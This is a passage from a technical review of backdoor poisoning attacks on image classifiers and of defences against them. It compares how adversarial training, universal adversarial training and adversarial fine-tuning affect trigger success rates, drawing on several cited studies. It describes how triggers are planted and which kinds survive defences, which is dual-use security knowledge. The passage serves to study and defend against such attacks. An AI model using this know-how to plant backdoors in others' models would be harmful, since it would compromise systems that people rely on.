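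The strength of the trigger at test time further complicates the comparison. Zeng and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 in the training images and 48/255 in the test images, and a stronger perturbation generally has more effect on any model. When Yang and colleagues tested Narcissus with 20 poisoned images and a budget of 10/255 throughout, it succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The pattern evidently has almost no effect of its own at that strength. Testing a clean model with the 48/255 trigger would show whether this is still true at the higher strength.

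*Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) uses a UAP computed on a clean model as the trigger. The simpler version of the attack adds this UAP to correctly labelled images of the target class. It succeeded 82% to 96% of the time on new CIFAR-10 networks of three designs. Optimising the poisoned images further raised the success rate to between 91% and 99%.

Lederer and colleagues also compared an optimised patch with an arbitrary one of the same size, using the same poisoning method:

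| Network | Arbitrary patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 95.9% |
| VGG11 | 25.3% | 97.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.0% | 41.7% |

The optimised patch did better by an average of 46 points, and there are two possible reasons. It may already fool a new network without any poisoning, or the network may learn it more easily because it resembles something that the data already links to the target class. Lederer and colleagues plot a trigger's success without poisoning but don't report the numbers.

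Lederer and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show that a UAP does not guarantee a successful attack. The simpler attack had an average success rate of 78.7% over all pairs of digits, but only 24.7% on one pair. The UAP alone would have done no better on that pair, unless the poisoning made the network less sensitive to the pattern. They suspect that the attack fails where the target digit is easy to recognise, the same problem that Turner and colleagues had with arbitrary patches.

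Wang and Zhao call on researchers to report how a proposed trigger affects clean models. If the trigger is also a strong UAP, its success rate on a clean model may already be so close to 100% that poisoning can't noticeably raise it. Testing the clean and poisoned models with a weaker version of the trigger would make any difference between them easier to see.

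## Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its prediction when someone changes an image within a fixed limit. Backdoor triggers are also changes to an image, and in experiments adversarial training disabled some of them almost completely but made others far more reliable. The outcome depends on the trigger, the labels of the poisoned images and the changes the training allows.

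### A trigger that works better after adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained networks on the same poisoned data with and without adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In their simple clean-label attack, they put a patch in the bottom-right corner of some images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet.

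They report poisoning 5% of the images. This presumably means 5% of the target class, since a single ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, that would be 250 images. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they did not make the poisoned images harder to classify, because doing so might have interfered with the adversarial training. They trained with PGD, using an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

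| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, the attack practically failed against ordinary training and succeeded about two thirds of the time after adversarial training. The increase also appeared when Weng and colleagues weakened the attack or changed the type of trigger:

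| Variant of the attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch, 5% poisoned | 64.1% | 99.9% | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| 1% poisoned | 15.2% | 88.9% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% | 3.4% | 63.5% |
| Smallest patch (1 pixel; 7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 31.1% | 69.8% | 3.7% | 18.2% |
| Watermark | 84.2% | 90.9% | 13.4% | 46.8% |
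| Blue channel removed in a small area | 33.5% | 72.4% | 1.1% | 16.4% |

Interval bound propagation, another way of making networks robust, had the same effect. It calculates how far a network's outputs could move under any allowed change to the input, and trains the network so that no such change alters its prediction. This training raised the patch's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the poisoned images, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 88.7% to 50.8%.

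The patch can also become more effective without any gain in robustness. Adding layers that smooth a network's internal signals raised the patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy under PGD attack stayed at zero. So the success of a clean-label patch depends on the network's design as well as on adversarial training.

### Does the model need the trigger more?

Weng and colleagues use Ilyas and colleagues' account to explain the increase. Adversarial training stops a model from relying on non-robust features, so the model depends more on robust ones. A visible patch that appears only on images of the target class is a robust feature that perfectly predicts the label. As evidence, Weng and colleagues show that saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, follow the visible objects more closely in the adversarially trained network. The maps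 illustrate the account but don't test it, because they don't show how much the network would have learned from the patch if other robust features had been easier to use.

Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack suggests how adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor. The attack became effective once they made the real content of the poisoned images harder to recognise. Adversarial training similarly obscures that content at every step, but PGD with a budget of 8/255 can barely alter a patch of black and white pixels. The patch is then one of the few reliable cues left in the poisoned images.

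The trigger in the last row of the table fits the account less well. It sets the blue value of each pixel in a small area to zero, and Weng and colleagues describe it as relying on non-robust features at the level of single pixels. Its success rate more than doubled on CIFAR-10, although it should have fallen if a robust model learned only robust features.

Much of the difficulty comes from using "robust" in two senses. The trigger is hard for people to notice, but a feature is formally robust if no change within the budget can reverse it. Lowering a blue value from 120 to 0 changes it by 120 brightness levels, and PGD with a budget of 8 can undo at most 8 of them. The trigger is therefore formally robust wherever the image contains a fair amount of blue. A single-pixel patch is also robust in this sense, though it hardly resembles the high-level shapes that Weng and colleagues describe.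 Their account holds only if it concerns what the training attack can remove, rather than what people can recognise.

They also found that triggers planted in adversarially trained networks were easier to remove. Neural Cleanse, followed by retraining, reduced the success rate of a complex watermark on ImageNet from 49.7% to 4.0% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 96.3% to 39.8% in an ordinary one. However, the poisoned images had correct labels in the first case and changed labels in the second, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to adversarial training.

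### Larger budgets and moving pixels

Gao and colleagues consider these findings incomplete, arguing that Weng and colleagues ignored the effects of the perturbation budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a range of budgets for each of four kinds of allowed change:

- Changes to pixel values with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 to 16/255.
- Changes to pixel values with an L2 budget of 64/255 to 512/255.
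- Spatial changes, which move pixels slightly and leave their colours alone.
- Perceptual changes, which may alter pixels freely as long as the image's representation inside a network stays close to the original.

A 3-by-3 checkerboard patch and Turner and colleagues' corner trigger were each tested on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with the correct labels kept. A cartoon blended faintly into the whole picture and the warping trigger WaNet were each tested on 5% of the images, with the labels changed.

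With L-infinity training, the two patch triggers succeeded more often at larger perturbation budgets, up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues' results would suggest. At that budget, the checkerboard trigger succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy on clean images was about 80%. At 16/255, the checkerboard almost never succeeded, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%, roughly a quarter lower than with ordinary training.

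The initial rise is hard to reconcile with another comparison in the same paper, where the checkerboard succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary training. Some experiments may have poisoned the data differently. This discrepancy doesn't affect the fall at 16/255, since success was 100% at 12/255.

Spatial training stopped the checkerboard patch from working in most cases, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. With a budget of 0.025, the patch succeeded 3.03% of the time and accuracy was 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch. If positions run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as in common image software, this budget lets each pixel of a 32-by-32 image move by up to 0.4 pixels. A shift of that size turns a row of alternating white (1) and black (0) pixels into alternating values of 0.6 and 0.4, because each new pixel mixes two old ones. The contrast falls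 from 1 to 0.2, while a smooth area such as sky hardly changes.

If this explanation is correct, the defence should work less well against a plain white square, where mixing affects only the edges. None of these experiments used a plain square as the patch.

The blended trigger, a large cartoon image, has broad areas that barely change when pixels move by a fraction of a position. Spatial adversarial training lowered its success rate only to about 80%. L-infinity training with a budget of 4/255 reduced it from 98.47% to 4.56%, with an accuracy of 87.17%. Training with changes to pixel values, spatial changes or perceptual changes easily disabled WaNet.

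### Random changes and combined training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because PGD computes several gradients for every training step. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether random changes would work as well. They used random pixel movements for the checkerboard and Gaussian noise for the blended cartoon, with σ setting the strength of each.

| Training on poisoned data | Checkerboard: accuracy | Checkerboard: trigger success | Blended cartoon: accuracy | Blended cartoon: trigger success |
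|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Random changes, σ = 0.05 | 89.73% | 77.17% | 91.70% | 88.82% |
| Random changes, σ = 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Random changes, σ = 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% | 83.28% | 23.38% |
| Random changes, σ = 0.2 | 63.92% | 14.23% | 79.38% | 12.53% |
| Adversarial (spatial for the checkerboard, L-infinity for the cartoon) | 84.21% | 3.03% | 87.17% | 4.56% |

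The fairest comparison is between models with similar accuracy. At σ = 0.1, random changes lowered accuracy about as much as adversarial training did, but both triggers still worked around half the time. The protection therefore depends on choosing the harmful change for each image rather than on general blurring or noise.

Random noise has the advantage of supporting mathematical guarantees. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random selection of training examples with noise on images, labels and test inputs. This makes it possible to certify predictions against any attacker who stays within set limits on the number of poisoned examples and the size of the changes. Adversarial training with PGD gives no such certificate, because a different attack might find a change that PGD missed.

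A defender doesn't know in advance whether the trigger is a patch or a blended pattern. Gao and colleagues therefore combined a small L-infinity budget of 2/255 with the spatial budget of 0.025, and called the result composite adversarial training. They tested it on seven triggers, this time with changed labels for the checkerboards and other simple patches. The table compares it with two methods that repair a finished model, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, and two that act during training, differentially private training and Anti-Backdoor Learning. Differentially private training limits each image's influence and adds noise to the updates. Anti-Backdoor Learning identifies suspicious images by their training loss and then makes the model unlearn them.

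| Defence | Needs clean images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 trigger success: average (highest) | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 trigger success: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.4% | 97.2% (100%) | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.2% | 79.0% (99.9%) | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Yes | 88.2% | 7.8% (18.6%) | 61.8% | 20.8% |
| Differentially private training | No | 70.7% | 75.5% (99.9%) | 23.2% | 48.0% |
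| Anti-Backdoor Learning | No | 80.5% | 61.2% (98.8%) | 64.3% | 45.1% |
| Composite adversarial training | No | 81.6% | 2.4% (5.5%) | 56.2% | 5.5% |

The composite method was the most consistent, though attacks using a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time on CIFAR-100. The method's main drawback is that it lowered accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Neural Attention Distillation, which requires clean images, lost much less accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was almost as effective there.

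Spatial changes were essential against patches. Combining them with L2 or perceptual changes worked about as well as combining them with L-infinity changes. L-infinity and perceptual changes together failed against patches because neither destroys a patch's shape.

Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the victim will use adversarial training. This attacker optimises small perturbations to 1% of the training images so that the trained model will respond to a trigger. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 48.68% of the time against ordinary training and 2.49% of the time against L-infinity adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. This is only modest evidence of security, because the attack was weak even against ordinary training, where it failed about half the time.

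### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum studied theoretically when a backdoor is possible. The attacker needs a model that classifies clean data correctly but assigns the attacker's chosen label to inputs with the trigger. The model can do both only if fitting the clean data leaves some of its behaviour undetermined. Manoj and Blum call the amount of this freedom memorization capacity.

For two classes, let h* be the classifier that gives every input its true label, and let H be the set of classifiers that training can produce. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which there are disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier in H assigns b_i to every input in X_i and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

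For linear classifiers, the capacity depends on how much of the input space the clean data fill. If each input has d numbers but the clean data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s when the attacker can add any pattern. In the small classifier, the planted number x₁₀₁ is a spare dimension because it is always 0 in clean data, although the formal result also requires bounded inputs and perfectly separable classes, which that example lacks. If the clean data reach every part of the space, the capacity may be zero.

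Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack meeting their definition exists exactly when the capacity, counting only the sets of inputs that an allowed trigger could produce, is at least 1. Their definition assumes that some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples without error, and that the trigger never changes an input's true class. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't grow with the size of the clean training set, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' successful attack using 115 poisoned images among about 600,000.

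Adversarial training can remove this freedom by applying each clean label to every allowed change to the example. Suppose a trigger lies within the training budget and is added to a picture of a 3. To fit the clean example, the model must answer "3" for every allowed change, including the one that adds the trigger. To fit a poisoned copy, it must answer "0" for the same triggered picture. No model can do both, so either the training loss stays high, which the defender can notice, or the model ignores the trigger.

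A theorem in the paper makes this precise for a learner who knows the set of possible triggers, has enough data and can minimise the adversarial loss exactly. Neural network training doesn't minimise the loss exactly, so Manoj and Blum ran an experiment on MNIST. Their trigger was a faint X in the top-left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. They added it to images of other digits, labelled those images as the target digit, and varied the poisoned share of the training set from 5% to 30%. The adversarial training used the same limit, an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

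With ordinary training, the trigger succeeded practically every time. With adversarial training, its success was between 0% and 6% for all ten target digits. The table shows the results for the target digit 0:

| Poisoned share | Training error, ordinary | Training error, adversarial | Test error, adversarial | Trigger success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
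| 15% | 1% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% | 1% | 33% | 6% | 5% |

The training error after adversarial training is always two or three points above the percentage of images that are poisoned. This would happen if the network classified nearly all the poisoned images as the digits they actually show. A defender who knows that clean MNIST data give an error of about 2% could therefore notice the poisoning from the training error alone. A small amount of poisoning would be much less obvious on a harder dataset, where adversarial training leaves a large error even on clean data.

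### The same dataset and budget with opposite results

Manoj and Blum trained on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, as did Weng and colleagues, so neither the dataset nor the budget can explain why they disagree.

| | Weng and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3-by-3 patch | X that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 |
| Is the trigger itself an allowed change? | No | Yes |
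| Labels of the poisoned images | Correct | Changed |
| Success after ordinary training | 17.2% | About 100% |
| Success after adversarial training | 67.2% | 0% to 6% |

The attacks differed so much in initial effectiveness because of their labels. An ordinary network can learn correctly labeled images without relying much on the patch, but when the labels are changed, the X is the only evidence for them. The patch attack's low starting point also left room for adversarial training to make it more effective, while the X attack could only become less effective.

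The size of the trigger is the more likely reason for the final results. PGD can remove the X from a poisoned image or add it to a clean one, but it can't do either with a patch that turns black pixels white. The CIFAR-10 experiments support this explanation. When Gao and colleagues tested the parts of their composite method separately, with changed labels on the patched images, L-infinity training alone was still ineffective against the checkerboard. A large patch can therefore survive this training whether or not the labels are changed. A direct test would use both triggers, each with changed and unchanged labels, in one network.

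### The small classifier under adversarial training

The example with 100 numbers shows both effects. Each number has a mean of 0.2 for class +1 and −0.2 for class −1, so an L-infinity budget of 0.4 can make one class look like the other. Any weight on these numbers then does more harm than good, so adversarial training reduces it to zero.

To give the model something else to learn from, suppose each input also has a number x₀ that equals the label, +1 or −1, in 80% of examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. When x₀ is correct, the worst change reduces its magnitude from 1 to 0.6 but doesn't flip its sign. An adversarially trained model relies on x₀ and reaches 80% accuracy, while an ordinary model can reach at least 97.7% with the 100 weak numbers. Real networks also lose accuracy under adversarial training, but less than in this example.

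The planted number x₁₀₁ is 0 in clean examples and 1 in poisoned ones. PGD can lower it to 0.6 in a poisoned example and raise it to 0.4 in a clean one. A network that responds only when x₁₀₁ is above 0.5 can still tell the two apart, so it can still use a trigger of size 1. If the trigger has size 0.3, PGD can erase it from a poisoned example or add it in full to a clean one, and the network can no longer use it reliably.

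A trigger of size 0.6 lies in between. PGD can lower it to 0.2 in poisoned examples and raise x₁₀₁ to 0.4 in clean ones, so the two ranges overlap, and the model can't classify both groups correctly under every allowed change. Since there are far more clean examples, it will probably stop using the trigger. In this example, only a trigger larger than twice the budget is safe from adversarial training. This assumes a network that can apply a threshold. If a purely linear classifier put weight on x₁₀₁, PGD could exploit that weight on every clean example, so the classifier might learn to ignore even a trigger of size 1.

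Adversarial training can also help a clean-label attack. With the same numbers, suppose the attacker takes 500 examples of class −1, sets x₁₀₁ to 1 in each, and keeps their labels. Without the trigger, an ordinary model misclassifies at most about 11 of them, because the 100 weak numbers together are right 97.7% of the time. The adversarially trained model has only x₀, which points to the wrong class in about 100 of them. The trigger therefore corrects a mistake in roughly nine times as many examples, and the model learns from those examples to follow the trigger when other evidence disagrees.

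Reducing the trigger during training can also increase its effect at test time. Suppose a model has to lower its score by 40 to fit the poisoned examples. With a trigger of size 1, it needs a weight of −40 on x₁₀₁. If PGD reduces the trigger to 0.6 during training, the model needs a weight of about −67. An attacker who uses the full trigger at test time lowers the score by about 67.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, found a related effect in ordinary training. They studied linear models in which an attacker adds a pattern of strength s to some examples of one class and changes their labels to the other. For a squared loss and a pattern unrelated to the classes, the weight that the model puts on the pattern is approximately

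A · s / (B + C · s²)

where A, B and C depend on the data, the model and the share of poisoned examples. The weight is zero at s = 0, peaks at s = √(B/C) and then falls, because a strong pattern is so easy to fit that a small weight is enough. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes behaved the same way. As the training trigger became stronger, its success at a fixed test strength first rose and then fell. Adversarial training that shrinks a very strong trigger might thus move it closer to the peak, though these results concern ordinary training and don't test that.

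### Does a trigger fail whenever it fits inside the budget?

The example suggests that adversarial training disables a trigger if the trigger fits inside the budget. This must hold for a perfectly robust model, because no change within the budget can alter its predictions, but real models are only partly robust. Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD, so a trigger within 8/255 could in principle still have made it misclassify about half of the images. On MNIST, the upper limit on the share of images a trigger could affect is much lower, and Manoj and Blum's results fall within it.

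*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparent exception. Its trigger is a targeted universal perturbation, planted in CIFAR-10 images with correct labels. After adversarial training, the trigger's success rate fell from 98.0% to 89.7% on a ResNet-18, from 90.1% to 85.8% on a VGG16 and from 81.1% to 64.3% on a DenseNet-121. The trigger remained effective, but these drops contradict the paper's conclusion that adversarial training doesn't lower the success rate.

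The ResNet-18 correctly classified 62.2% of the test images under PGD. If the trigger had been within the budget of the PGD test, and PGD had always found the most harmful change, the trigger could have fooled the network on at most about 42% of images from other classes. It fooled the network on 89.7%, so either the trigger exceeded that budget or PGD failed to find a change that worked on most images. The first explanation fits the rule. It also fits the network's accuracy on clean images, which was 88.6%, close to the 87.2% that Gao and colleagues got with a small budget of 4/255.

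The rule is less useful for predicting which triggers will survive. The checkerboard patch changes some pixels by far more than 16/255, yet L-infinity training with that budget disabled it. The ratio of trigger size to budget can't be the reason, because the MNIST patch survived a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255. Training with 16/255 on CIFAR-10 may be so difficult that the network fails to learn a pattern found in only 250 images. The loss of accuracy on clean images is consistent with this explanation. Repeating the experiment with more poisoned images would show whether the trigger comes back.

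The blended cartoon is a clearer exception. To stay within 4/255 at every pixel of every image, such a trigger would need a blending strength α below about 0.016. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the attack, used values such as 0.2. At that strength, a black pixel under a white part of the pattern changes by 51/255, almost thirteen times the budget. Unless Gao and colleagues used a far fainter pattern, their trigger failed despite being well outside the budget.

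A trigger's total size may matter less than the size of the part the network uses to recognise it. Photographs contain broad light and dark areas, so the coarse shapes of a faint cartoon are hard to distinguish from ordinary content. Its fine edges stand out more, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Flynn and colleagues likewise found that triggers work best along directions in which the data vary least. If an ordinary network recognises the cartoon mainly by its faint edges, a change of 4/255 could hide much of what the network relies on. The checkerboard patch does not have this weakness, because its fine detail is also its strongest contrast.

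If this explanation is right, a blended pattern with only coarse shapes would be harder to plant, and increasing α would eventually make the cartoon survive L-infinity training. Researchers could test both predictions by training at a fixed budget and varying only the pattern's strength and coarseness.

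## Training against universal perturbations and triggers together

Adversarial training also protects against universal perturbations within its budget, since these are the special case in which every image gets the same change. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, call the average loss that adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk, and define a universal risk in which one δ has to serve for all images:

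universal risk = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The universal risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk and can be far smaller. In the small classifier that adds 100 numbers, an attacker with a budget of 0.4 who adapts the change to each input causes errors on 97.7% of inputs. A fixed change pushes one class over the boundary and the other further away from it, so it causes errors on only about 49%.

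Real networks show a similar gap. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It classified 45.8% of test images correctly when PGD attacked each image separately, but 86.1% under a universal perturbation of the same size, about a percentage point below its accuracy on clean images. However, the training had lowered clean accuracy by eight points, mostly to resist attacks much stronger than a universal one.

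### Updating one perturbation during training

A defender concerned only with universal perturbations could compute a few for a trained network, add them to the training images and continue training. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the benefit as marginal. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the perturbations it has seen, so an attacker can compute a new one.

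Computing a new universal perturbation from scratch at every training step would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep a single δ throughout training and update it as the network changes. For each batch of images, their method takes an ordinary training step on the images with δ added. It then changes δ by

δ ← δ + ε · sign( average gradient of the loss with respect to δ )

and clips the result to the budget. This universal adversarial training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A low-cost version computes the gradients for the network and for δ in the same pass, which removes almost all the extra time.

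The table gives accuracy instead of attack success rates because these are untargeted attacks. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 10/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet network was AlexNet, an early image classifier.

| Dataset and training | Clean images | Universal perturbation | PGD on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
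| CIFAR-10, universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% | – |
| ImageNet, universal | 49.5% | 42.0% | – |
| ImageNet, universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, the universal perturbation raised the error rate from 4.8% to 90.8% for the ordinary network, but only from 6.5% to 8.2% for the network trained against universal perturbations. This training lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 points on ImageNet. It gave much less protection than PGD training against attacks on individual images.

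### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Mummadi and colleagues propose shared adversarial training, which splits each batch into groups of s images and uses PGD to compute one perturbation per group from the group's average gradient. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. As s grows, the attack comes closer to a universal one, because separate perturbations for two groups give the attacker at least as much freedom as one perturbation for both. The method takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training.

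The attack needs a cap on the loss of each image. Without one, it could raise the average loss by making the network extremely confident in a wrong answer on a few images while leaving the rest correct. Mummadi and colleagues chose a cap that stops the loss from rising further once the probability of the right class falls below 0.2.

They measured robustness as the size of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that makes a network misclassify 75% of images. The table gives this size in brightness levels out of 255, for networks that had similar clean accuracy after the two kinds of adversarial training. The ImageNet networks distinguish 200 classes.

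| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Smallest perturbation found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, shared by 64 images | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| ImageNet, shared by 32 images | 72.7% | 25.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training of any kind, and sharing adds a modest amount. Sharing helps most clearly when clean accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, it raised the smallest perturbation from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy.

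Sharing helped more in a task where the network labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker wanted the network to output the labels of one particular scene whatever the camera showed. The smallest successful universal perturbation was about 20 levels for the undefended network, 62.5 after adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training. Shared training protected less well than adversarial training against perturbations made for a single image, where the smallest successful perturbation was 5.9 levels after shared training and 11 after adversarial training.

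Mummadi and colleagues explain this by noting that a perturbation made for one image can both add patterns of the target scene and weaken the edges of objects already in the image. A universal perturbation relies on added patterns because the attacker can't weaken edges without knowing where they will be. Shared training mainly teaches the network to resist these patterns.

If that is right, shared training might also help against faint planted triggers, because they too add the same pattern to every image. The experiments used only clean training data, so they don't test this.

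### What the remaining perturbations look like

The two papers describe universal perturbations for robust networks differently. Shafahi and colleagues found that the geometric textures typical of ordinary networks largely disappeared, while Mummadi and colleagues found that the perturbations became smoother and sometimes resembled objects.

The difference probably comes from the size of the perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues limited the size to 8 or 10 levels, where attacks on their robust networks mostly failed. Mummadi and colleagues increased it until the attack succeeded on 75% of images. Recognisable shapes may appear only once the perturbation is large enough for the attack to work.

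Some of those perturbations were strong enough to hide a cat completely in a CIFAR-10 picture, so a person could not have classified the result either. A mistake on such an image is weak evidence of a weakness in the network.

An untargeted universal perturbation made an undefended ImageNet network assign almost every image to the same wrong class. After either kind of adversarial training, the perturbation still caused errors, but they were spread over many more classes, so it behaved less like a trigger.

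### Natural triggers in robust networks

Natural triggers can be much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports a search for natural triggers in five ResNet-50 networks, each adversarially trained on ImageNet with a different L2 budget. If spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, a budget of 1.0 changes each colour value by less than one level out of 255, and a budget of 5.0 changes it by about three. A patch or a colour filter changes many values by far more.

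The search still found patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time on networks trained with small budgets. For the network trained with a budget of 5.0, it needed patches much larger than the researchers' limit. That network's clean accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary one.

For triggers that change an image's style or colours through its internal features, the success rate followed no steady trend, and was 20% at a budget of 1.0 but 60% at 3.0. With one network per budget, part of the difference may be chance, and a gradient search can miss a trigger that exists. Even so, raising the budget from 1.0 to 3.0 clearly did not remove the problem.

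Retraining on the triggers themselves worked better. Besides retraining a CIFAR-10 network on patches, as described earlier, the researchers retrained one on feature-space triggers, keeping the correct labels both times. They then searched both networks for several kinds of trigger:

| | Original network | Retrained on patches | Retrained on feature-space triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
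| Fixed patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Sunrise-like change of style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |
| Half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports an accuracy loss below 2%, but the loss was about 1.1 points for the feature-space triggers and just over 2 for the patches. Each kind of retraining worked best against triggers similar to those in the training images, so a defender who trains only on patches remains exposed to style changes.

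### Adversarial examples in place of the unknown trigger

The defender usually doesn't know which trigger pattern was planted, so Niu and colleagues train on the backdoored network's own adversarial examples instead. They rely on their finding that the network's internal representations of these examples resemble those of triggered images, but Abad and colleagues' results cast doubt on that finding.

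The simplest version needs a small set of clean images, about 5% of the training set. An untargeted attack perturbs each image, and the network then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels. If these images activate the backdoor, the network learns to link that activation to many different classes instead of the attacker's class. A second round of training on the unperturbed images restores accuracy.

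The full method, Progressive Unified Defense, can start from images that may be poisoned. It repeats the two rounds and averages the successive networks into a more stable one. It then compares this network's class scores with those of the original backdoored network and removes images on which the scores differ strongly, because these are probably poisoned. It also uses a separate statistical filter to look for more poisoned images. Finally, it trains the network to raise its loss on the removed images, so that the network unlearns the attacker's label.

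The table shows trigger success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The full method used a random 10% of the poisoned training set, and the other two methods used clean images.

| Backdoor | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% (94.7%) | 6.5% (85.8%) | 1.1% (94.2%) | 1.4% (93.3%) |
| Blended image | 100% (94.6%) | 11.3% (87.5%) | 0.9% (94.0%) | 0.6% (92.0%) |
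| WaNet | 99.5% (94.2%) | 12.8% (93.4%) | 0.5% (94.3%) | 0.8% (94.1%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning already removes most of the effect, so these results don't prove that adversarial examples act as stand-ins for the trigger. Fine-tuning the same network on perturbations computed for a clean network would be a fairer test of that explanation. If those perturbations worked equally well, the resemblance to the trigger would not matter.

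The defence also protects against adversarial examples. For the blended backdoor, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.2% to 59.4%. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 76.1% under attack and 92.3% on clean images, while adversarial training reached 77.5% and 89.5%. The attack in that comparison was probably mild, since Shafahi et al. and Weng et al. report only 46% to 49% accuracy for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at 8/255.

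The unlearning step mainly reduces the trigger's success rate, while the extra filter mainly improves accuracy under PGD. In tests with the blended backdoor, an earlier version without averaging, the filter or unlearning had 50.6% accuracy under PGD and a trigger success rate of 1.15%. Adding only unlearning reduced trigger success to 0.48% but left accuracy under PGD at 50.7%. Adding only the filter raised accuracy under PGD to 61.1% but barely changed trigger success.

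### Poisoning that weakens adversarial training

An attacker can also poison training data to undermine the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022; not the team that searched for natural triggers) studies an attacker who slightly perturbs every training image but keeps its correct label. The perturbations strengthen the non-robust features of the image's own class. The attacker uses no trigger and aims to make the trained network vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

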